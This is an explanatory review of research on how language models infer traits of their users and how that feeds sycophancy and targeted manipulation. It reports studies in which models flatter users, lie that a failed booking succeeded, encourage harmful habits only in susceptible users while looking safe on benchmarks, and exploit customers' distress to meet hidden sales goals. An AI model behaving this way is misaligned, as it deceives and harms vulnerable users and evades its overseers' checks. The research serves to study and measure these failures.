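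The general arrangement of emotions does not seem to require assistant training. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated part of the work on the base version of Gemma-2-27B, using stories written by Claude. The main axis, from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, accounted for 26.7% of the variation, compared with about 27% in Claude. This fits the idea that chat models inherit much of their understanding of people from pretraining. Hollowell did not repeat the comparison between speakers.

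*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar arrangement for character traits in Qwen3-32B. The user and the assistant took turns describing characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience. Probes found one set of directions for the character under discussion and a nearly unrelated set for the previous one. Neither set was reserved for the user or the assistant, although the user's descriptions remained readable for longer. The results were the same when the two speakers described themselves instead of invented characters, so in this model, at least, information about the user had no set of directions of its own.

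Bogdan and Lindsey also found that the model did not use everything a probe could read. The activations for one character contained the previous character's traits, and the model used these to detect conflicts between the two. But when asked directly who was tall, it used the original description instead.

All of these methods assume that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation, which is not always true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes to separate true answers from false ones in Gemma 3. During a role-played conversation about the model's own consciousness, the probes' readings reversed for questions on that subject but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. The team did not test user traits, but a probe for a user's age or trust in AI could fail in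 a similar way. A researcher might then mistake a change in what the direction means for a change in the model's picture of the user.

### Whether models disclose what they infer

Asking a model what it assumes about its user would be the simplest safeguard, since users cannot inspect activations, but it does not work reliably. In the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, the model mostly answered "child" when asked for the user's age group, even for conversations that the probe classified correctly. That model is very small, but larger ones may decline to guess. Multiple-choice questions avoid many of these refusals. In the study by Holmov and colleagues, the average share of conversations without a usable answer was below 5% for every model, although it reached 14.4% when they asked Llama-3.1-8B about political orientation.

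Newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning might reveal assumptions that nobody asked about. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, 2026) tested this with users the models could recognize. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model the user's account email address. The researchers varied that address and a stored name and job across 280 identities, while keeping the tasks the same.

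Claude reported slightly less confidence in its own behaviour when the user was a prominent person in AI. It first said what it would do in an ethical dilemma, then how sure it was that it would do so. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower for these users than for ordinary Americans, and 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Yet across the study's main tasks, Claude mentioned recognizing the user in its reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%.

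The researchers then compared 24 models, using Askell's identity and four controls. Twenty-two reported lower confidence with her, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning texts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models in the comparison did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among newer models, at 63%. The changes in behaviour did not shrink as mentions of the user became rarer.

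The study shows that reading a model's reasoning can miss an influence of the user's identity on its answers, but it does not show that the models were hiding anything. For the main Claude runs, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the user's identity. Most of the change in confidence remained when the researchers turned reasoning off, which suggests that much of the effect arises outside the written reasoning. The researchers told the models the user's identity and did not test traits inferred from conversation, and most of the effects were small.

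Tools that translate activations into text may reveal some of what the reasoning leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They applied the tool to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the user's mention of vodka to champagne.

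The descriptions led the researchers to look for a fault in the training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language. Even with loss masking, such examples reward a model for guessing the user's "real" language from slight cues.

The tool can also invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its broad themes were more reliable than its specific claims, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. In the Russian case, the training data independently supported the tool's output. A claim that a model takes its user to be lonely or gullible would also need independent evidence, such as from changing the relevant cue in the conversation and seeing whether the reply changes.

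## How a picture of the user leads to sycophancy

Changing a cue about the user can make a model's answer worse. A model may answer a trivia question correctly, then endorse a wrong answer to the same question when the user says they believe it. This is factual sycophancy, which means endorsing a false claim because the user appears to believe it. Social sycophancy means validating a user's conduct, feelings or framing more than an honest assessment supports, such as telling a man who skipped his sister's wedding for a football match that he did nothing wrong.

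A model is often right to agree with a user. If a user says that a museum has closed for repairs, a model that had recommended the museum should suggest something else. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change of answer by the support the model had for it at the time. By this standard, an unsupported guess deserves little weight even if it is right.

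Good measures of sycophancy have to distinguish it from changing an answer for good reason. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, first labels the user's claim, for instance as valid, contested or refuted, and counts agreement as a failure only when the claim needed correcting. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha) tests both whether a model accepts correct suggestions and whether it resists wrong ones. If it tested only resistance, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

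### When agreement earns approval

Suppose users ask a model what it thinks of a disputed tax, and training rewards replies that users approve of. A reply that matches the user's view wins approval with probability 0.8, and one that clashes with it wins approval with probability 0.5. A balanced reply wins approval with probability 0.68, whatever the user thinks. If q is the probability that this user supports the tax, given the conversation so far, a reply in favour of the tax wins approval with probability

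0.8q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.3q

This is higher than 0.68 only if q is above 0.6.

| Probability that the user supports the tax | Approval for supporting the tax | Approval for a balanced reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

If the model can't distinguish supporters of the tax from opponents and the two are equally common, a balanced answer gets the most approval. If the user has mentioned campaigning for the tax, the probability q that they support it might be 0.9, and taking their side gets approval nine percentage points more often than a balanced answer does. This kind of sycophancy requires both a picture of the user and a reward for approval. If training rewarded only accuracy, it would not favor changing the answer to suit the user's politics.

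Cruder kinds of sycophancy, such as praise that almost everybody likes, earn approval without any picture of the individual user. If 70% of all users supported the tax, supporting it every time would also win more approval than balanced replies, at 71%. The threshold for agreeing depends on the invented numbers too. If balanced replies won approval 74% of the time, the model would have to be more than 80% sure of the user's view before agreeing won more approval.

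### Training on people's approval

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether people prefer agreement, using three collections of human judgments. In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. In Chatbot Arena, website visitors voted on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment contains judgments from annotators in five countries and was built to study differences in values. An AI grader scored how much each reply agreed with the user.

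| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference is much weaker than in the tax example, and much of it concerned claims that it was right to agree with. The result also depends on who is judging. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable reply's win rate was 23.4 points higher than its loss rate in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won.

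A weak preference can still matter, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever raises the score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a collection full of valid claims might reward agreement for good reasons but still teach a model to agree in general.

AI judges used in training can also make a model more sycophantic. The same researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Among randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

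The best-known case of training on users' approval is an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

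In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A small group of users tried the update before release and liked it, but their approval was the same kind of signal that had gone into the reward. The checks therefore failed in much the same way as testing a dialogue system on the simulator used to train it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

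The episode is good evidence that rewarding a widely used model for user approval can make it more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that the model's picture of the user plays a role, because a model that flatters everyone also gets thumbs-ups. OpenAI reported no comparison that isolated the effect of the new reward. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

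### Users who seem to want reassurance

A model trained for approval still has to infer what a particular person would approve of. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) showed a model a user's message and asked for its three most likely "mental models" of the writer, with a probability for each. One person asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, and GPT-4o gave 50% to frustration at being excluded, 30% to a wish for justification and 20% to resentment of social rules.

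The researchers took 500 messages from each of six collections. Three of the collections were about personal problems: requests for advice, messages about conflicts with other people, and posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum in which the writer was in the wrong. In these three, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of them. For trivia questions, many of which included the user's own guess, "seeking confirmation" was among the most common phrases, at 15%. For ordinary WildChat messages, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

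These descriptions may often be correct. People who ask whether they behaved badly frequently want reassurance. When annotators chose the best of several descriptions by GPT-4o, they rated the chosen description's accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. A model could therefore flatter someone even with an accurate picture of them.

To measure the assumptions more precisely, Cheng and colleagues had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. They expected higher scores on six, including seeking validation, seeking emotional support and being right, to correlate with more sycophancy, and higher scores on the other three (seeking information, practical help and objectivity) to correlate with less. When a model scored the user before replying, its score for seeking emotional support correlated with emotional validation in the reply (0.62), and its score for being right correlated with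 acceptance of the user's framing (0.47).

They also scored eight real conversations, each more than 500 turns long, from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm in exchanges that fed their delusions. Scores for the assumptions linked to sycophancy rose over the conversations when GPT-4o or Gemini did the scoring, but fell when Llama-3.3-70B did. The researchers suspect that Llama handles long texts less well.

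Linear probes trained to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models separated high scores from low ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini, so this result shows that Llama's activations contain clues to how another model would describe the user, but it doesn't show what Llama itself assumes.

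Steering the model's activations along the probes' directions gives better evidence. Steering towards any of the six assumptions linked to sycophancy generally made replies more emotionally validating and vaguer, and steering away from them had the opposite effect. Steering towards users who want information or practical help reduced validation and made the model slightly less likely to accept a flawed premise. Steering towards a user who wants objectivity made replies more indirect, contrary to the researchers' prediction, possibly because objective answers are less opinionated and so less blunt.

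The edits lowered a separate reward model's score for the general quality of replies by at most about 10%, while steering directly along directions for sycophancy lowered it by more than half. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions are a step between the message and the sycophantic reply. They also acknowledge that the directions might reflect related features of the language, or that some other internal variable might be responsible. One of the measured effects, more comforting replies, is also unsurprising when researchers push the model towards "this person wants comfort".

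Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy. It also did little to improve answers to questions that contained false beliefs about cancer, perhaps because changing a model's picture of the user doesn't give the model medical knowledge it lacks.

In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) changed the user's words but kept the facts of the situation the same. Adding emotional pressure or requests for validation often increased social sycophancy, while presenting the opposing view tended to reduce it. The model's judgment of the user was therefore responding to what the user seemed to want.

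### Do models copy how people talk to each other?

Cheng and colleagues attribute these assumptions to training on conversations between people, in which a question like "Did I mess up?" is often a request for comfort. The models apply the same norm to their users, although people expect something different from a machine.

To test this, the researchers had crowdworkers read questions and choose between informational, esteem (validation or encouragement) and emotional support. Some workers chose the kind they thought the person asking was mainly seeking. Others chose the kind they would expect if they asked an AI system the same question. The table gives the share who chose esteem or emotional support.

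| Questions | Sought from people | Expected from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 48 written to seek validation indirectly | 94% | 58% |
| 50 from "Am I the Asshole?" | 68% | 54% |

The models gave these messages an average validation-seeking score above 0.72, which the researchers see as closer to what people seek from each other than from AI. Because a score isn't the same as a share of people, they also counted how often a model rated the assumptions linked to sycophancy above the others. This happened more often than crowdworkers expected this kind of support from AI.

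The two groups answered different questions, which may have widened the gap. A person can want comfort from a chatbot but expect it to give facts, and Cheng and colleagues note that stated expectations may not match preferences. In a further task, annotators judged the writer's intent in both conditions, and the only difference was whether the text was called a "message" or a "user message to an AI". They still saw more demand for information and practical help when the message was to an AI, so the wording of the questions doesn't explain the whole gap. But even for messages to an AI, more than half of the answers in the table were for esteem or emotional support, so a model that assumed users wanted such support would be right more often than wrong.

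The claim about where the assumptions come from is less secure, because people on the Reddit forum had told these posters they were in the wrong. A model that copied how people answer such posts would be blunt. Human conversation includes strangers giving verdicts as well as friends giving comfort, so something has to determine which norms the model follows.

Differences between models also suggest that later training matters. GPT-4o scored highest on the assumptions linked to sycophancy and Gemini scored highest on those linked to less sycophancy, though both presumably learned from much similar web text. A direct test would give the same messages to a base model and its chat version, and vary whether the text addresses a person or an AI. The base model should also make the assumptions if they come from pretraining, while the chat version should make them more strongly if they come from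 approval training.

### Agreement as a response to evidence

Factual sycophancy may not depend on what the user wants. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model that adopts a user's mistaken claim is treating it like any other new information, but giving it too much weight.

In one experiment, researchers took multiple-choice questions that four models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) had answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option and varied the source of the endorsement. The models changed their answers far more often when the endorsement came from an expert, textbook or lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with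 the source. The user still had some special influence, since an unsupported claim was more persuasive from the user than from a friend the user mentioned.

Another experiment varied the audience. The models learned either that the user would see their answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's mistake shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions. To check that the models had registered who would read the answer, the researchers added a points game in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

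This is good evidence against the idea that models withhold the right answer to please the reader. It doesn't rule out approval training as a cause. A model that learned from rewards to agree could keep agreeing whoever was reading, and the instructions in both conditions said that only correctness counted.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on exam questions. When the user stated a wrong belief, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. Claiming to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. This suggests the agreement wasn't sensible updating, which would give an expert's opinion more weight than a beginner's. In the Llama model, the activations for the three claimed levels of expertise largely overlapped.

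Three of the seven, OPT, Falcon and Pythia, were base models with no approval training. Yet even the least agreeable model chose the user's wrong option 46.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. So approval training isn't necessary for this behaviour, and some of it may just be repeating a letter from the prompt. The weak effect of expertise seems to conflict with the results of Shapira and colleagues, but their models are much newer, and their prompts described other people's reliability, while a user who claims to be an expert offers no proof.

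When Wang and colleagues also changed "I believe" to "They believe", agreement fell by 13.6 points on average. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *BASIL* to separate the effect of an opinion from the effect of the user holding it. They asked models for probabilities with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user. The tasks were predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a given culture. The table shows shifts towards the opinion in log-odds. A shift of 0.075 moves a probability of 50% to 52%, and a shift of 0.624 moves it to 65%.

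| Model | Shift when a third party holds the opinion | Extra shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The user's opinion influenced every model more than a third party's did, which the information in the opinion can't explain by itself. The difference was small in the two commercial models. For GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the total shift also occurred when the opinion was a third party's. Some of the shift toward a third party's opinion may also be sycophancy, because a user who mentions only one person's view may seem to share it.

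Atwell and colleagues also calculated how far each model should have moved, given its own stated probabilities. The user's opinion usually made the error larger if the model was already overreacting to evidence, but if the model was underreacting, the opinion usually brought it closer to the consistent answer by accident.

### One behaviour or several

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model more likely to reject correct suggestions. In a comparison where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. With credible sources, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the well-supported corrections. Telling a model not to defer to the user also made it less likely to accept suggestions from other sources.

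Shapira and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing those whose removal they expected to make sycophantic answers less likely. Sycophancy fell, even on questions and phrasings not used to choose the weights, and general ability stayed about the same. The models also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, including when those sources were right.

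The researchers then selected 1,000 weights again, using only examples with reliable sources, and about a third matched the original selection. By comparison, repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Factual sycophancy and ordinary updating therefore seem to share some, but not all, of their mechanisms.

They found no consistent evidence that the same weights support social sycophancy. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that steering the model's assumptions about the user had a weak effect on its factual answers. Both results suggest that factual and social sycophancy have partly separate causes. Factual sycophancy depends largely on how much weight the model gives a claim, and social sycophancy on what the user seems to want.

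The separation may not be the same in every model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on a factual error with giving in on an opinion, such as endorsing a user's strongly held view after staying neutral. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual cases detected opinion cases with an AUC of 0.91. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of probe had an AUC of only 0.61. Steering vectors for the two kinds pointed in similar directions in Gemma (a cosine similarity of 0.84) and in almost unrelated directions in Llama (−0.11).

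The researchers read the activations at the end of the model's reply, after it had already given in or held firm, so the probes may have picked up differences in what the model had just written and are weak evidence about its picture of the user. The distinction was still useful, since separate vectors in Llama cut sycophancy about opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for one combined vector.

### Memory profiles and long conversations

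*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how a user's history affects sycophancy. The researchers collected two weeks of conversations between 38 students at American colleges and GPT 4.1 Mini. They then asked five models for advice on ten situations, adapted from Reddit posts, in which the writer had been in the wrong. The models received either no history, the student's full conversations, or a short memory profile that summarized them. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user might have done something wrong.

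| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Gemini was the least sycophantic model without history, but its sycophancy rose the most with a profile, so a test without context could give a misleading ranking. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, so its effect is hard to attribute to the picture of the user alone. In the two models checked, how well the model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to this kind of sycophancy. Unrelated conversations written by ChatGPT also raised this sycophancy, by 5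 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

The picture of the user did matter in a second task. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanation reflected their own views. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, because explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer them. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model understood the student's views very accurately than when it didn't understand them at all. This fits the tax example, since siding with someone helps only when the model is fairly sure which side they are on. The same pattern would also appear if the model were just trying to personalize its explanations.

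Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect in a larger test, where placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Conversations with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. So part of the increase seems to come from the social tone of the earlier text and not from what it reveals about the user.

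Memory software can also increase sycophancy by losing part of the conversation. For *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a question to which it was relevant. They counted how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched to the answer the misconception implied. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it was given the full conversation and 41.2% when it was given only what the memory product Mem0 had saved. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. On science and medicine, GPT-5.2's rate rose much less, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

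The likely cause is that the software saved the user's belief but not the assistant's correction. The rate with Mem0 was 42.1% when the assistant in the original conversation had criticized the misconception, barely lower than the 43.7% when it had been supportive. When the user had also admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Models also followed stored beliefs that were correct, switching from a wrong answer on a moral question to the right one 72% to 87% of the time. This looks more like updating on a one-sided record than trying to win approval.

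### How sycophantic current models are

Measured rates of sycophancy in current models vary by topic and by study. In Anthropic's study of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, where there is often no agreed answer to correct the user with. Most of the rates in the study by Jain and colleagues are much higher, but that study used only situations in which the user was in the wrong.

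A model can also mislead people without agreeing with anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule about groups of three numbers with help from GPT-5.1. Everyone began with 2, 4, 6, and the rule was that all the numbers had to be even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will become more confident, although the new example fits the true rule just as well.

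Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that examples chosen to fit a person's guess can mislead even a perfectly rational person who assumes the examples are independent of that guess. If many such people each receive one example chosen this way, their beliefs don't change on average. But someone who keeps receiving examples that fit the same guess grows steadily surer of it.

In the experiment, 5.9% of people found the rule with GPT-5.1's normal behaviour, compared with 29.5% when the examples had nothing to do with their guesses. This behaviour also raised people's confidence about as much as instructing the model to confirm their guesses did. Confirmation can't fully explain the low success rate, though, because only 14.1% found the rule when the model chose examples to contradict their guesses.

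## When a picture of the user makes manipulation possible

A sycophantic model uses its picture of the user to tell them what they want to hear. A model could use the same picture to change what the user does, for instance by identifying which worry would get them to buy travel insurance. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how the influence works.

### Manipulation, persuasion and tailoring

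Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as the harmful kind of persuasion, which gets around a person's ability to reason by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up to the person's scrutiny. Deception is one kind of manipulation. Coercion is different because it takes away options instead of interfering with how someone weighs them.

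Tailoring means fitting a message to its recipient, and both honest and manipulative persuaders do it. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant whether to get a flu vaccine. The assistant infers her job from her vocabulary and cites trial results instead of using an everyday analogy. This is tailored persuasion but not manipulation, because the argument would be just as good if she knew why the assistant had chosen it.

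Sycophancy follows the user's wishes, but it can become a means of manipulation when the assistant uses it to steer the user. If a man nervously shares his first novel, an assistant that calls a dull chapter gripping is being sycophantic. If the assistant adds that an editor would only spoil the book, so that he keeps working with the assistant instead, it is using flattery to manipulate him.

An assistant can also manipulate a user through timing. Suppose it infers from a woman's late-night messages that her mood is low, and picks that moment to remind her that a subscription offer is about to end. The reminder may be true, but it relies on her being less able to weigh the offer. If she had instead asked the assistant to suggest phoning a friend whenever she seemed low, the suggestion would use the same inference and timing, but it would help her carry out her own decision.

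The definition also requires the influence to be deliberate, which is hard to establish for a language model, so researchers look for signs of manipulation in its replies, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms of manipulation. It always bypasses the person's judgment, and if it works, it may also leave them worse off.

### Would an informed user approve?

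Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adapting to a user is probably legitimate if the user would endorse it when fully informed. The nurse would probably approve of getting trial results, but the woman would probably object if she learned that the assistant had waited until she was feeling low to mention the offer.

The rule is less clear for a man who wants to stop gambling and tells his assistant to use whatever works. When he is about to place a bet, the assistant reminds him how disappointed his daughter was last time, because it has learned that this hurts him most. He agreed to this in advance, but he may resent it at the time and be grateful a month later. He could be fully informed on all three occasions, so the rule needs an added clause specifying which judgment counts. His calm decision in advance seems the best guide, provided he can withdraw it.

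A person's approval after being influenced is weaker evidence, because the influence may have changed the values they judge it by. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment that partly deals with this problem. People rate the quality of advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive, then rate it again after learning about the incentive. A lower second rating would suggest that they had not endorsed the influence when they were uninformed.

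### How training could single people out

The main worry about training is that a model could learn to manipulate a few people while treating everyone else well. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The model can tell susceptible users from others.
2. Training rewards an outcome that susceptible users can be pushed towards, such as a thumbs-up or a purchase.
3. The people who check the model mostly see its conversations with ordinary users.

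Suppose people ask a chatbot about a harmful habit, and 2% of them would approve of a reply that encourages it. The table gives invented probabilities of a thumbs-up.

| What the model does | Susceptible 2% | Other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.116 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.802 |

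A model does best by being honest with everyone unless it can tell users apart, in which case it gains slightly by targeting susceptible users. Encouraging a susceptible user raises the chance of approval by 0.60, while encouraging an ordinary user lowers it by 0.70. Targeting a user therefore improves the expected chance of approval only if the model is more than 54% sure that the user is susceptible. If it starts out 2% sure, it would need a clue about 57 times as common among susceptible users as among others to reach that threshold.

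Checks could easily miss the result. If only 1% of all conversations concern harmful habits, a susceptible user appears in one conversation in 5,000, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of including no such user.

### Rewarding simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this argument with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

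In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling at all.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. The researchers divided these users into two groups. Users in the first group had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. Users in the second group seemed independent and rewarded appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising the others normally.

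The researchers then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce it in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of it, which is harder to detect. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

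The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training methods can produce a targeted strategy when one earns more reward, but weaker evidence about how often the necessary conditions hold. The susceptible users' backgrounds nearly labelled them as susceptible, a much stronger clue than most conversations provide. Williams and colleagues found that targeting persisted when the backgrounds didn't call these users gullible, but the groups still differed in other ways. The researchers also told the simulated users how to react. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people would react similarly.

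### When the model can't see what users want

A follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), shows what happens when the clues are weak. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be empathetic, using a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model was not told this. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", half of them by people the forum had judged to be at fault.

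The model became more willing to tell everyone that they weren't in the wrong, and did not learn to target particular users. Before training, it said this to 34% of the posters who were at fault. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in the training data raised that rate by 3 to 4 points, while training without such users left it almost unchanged. The model could still distinguish at-fault posters from blameless ones about as well as before, because it also sided with blameless posters more often. Asking the model to say if they were wrong gave at-fault posters no measurable protection. The rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who made no request.

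When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model did target users according to that goal. It sided with at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It sided with at-fault users who didn't want validation 5 to 33 percentage points less often than before training, depending on the training run and on which AI judge labelled the replies.

These results fit the argument's first premise. In the hidden-goal training, a user's goal could be inferred from the opening message with only 63% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing, so the model had little basis for treating users differently. Under the same reward, a model that inferred goals better might shift from being lenient with everyone to targeting particular users. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and they used only one family of simulator. Their result also shows that hiding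 a user's traits from a model does not make an approval reward safe, because the harm may spread to all users.

### Goals set by a business

A model can also target people without being trained to, if a business gives it a goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the system message told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

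The researchers built 540 such choices and first recorded which option each model preferred. They then made the other option the hidden goal, so that any shift towards it came mainly from the instruction. Each message that revealed a vulnerability had a matched version that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". The measure of targeting is a difference between two differences:

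τ = (vulnerable with goal − vulnerable without goal) − (control with goal − control without goal)

Each term is the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. Sympathy or a plain explanation of costs doesn't count. Suppose the goal raises this share from 2% to 22% for anxious customers and from 2% to 14% for calm ones. Then τ is 20 − 12, or 8 percentage points.

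Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 exploited distress or money trouble to do so. In the nine open models, τ was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. It was slightly negative for customers who said they knew little about the subject and near zero for those with nobody to talk to.

The exceptions show that a model can recognize a vulnerability without exploiting it. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the goal. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31% of replies when the instruction was stated openly, but its τ for money trouble was −6.7. It advised one customer who was short of money against buying the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

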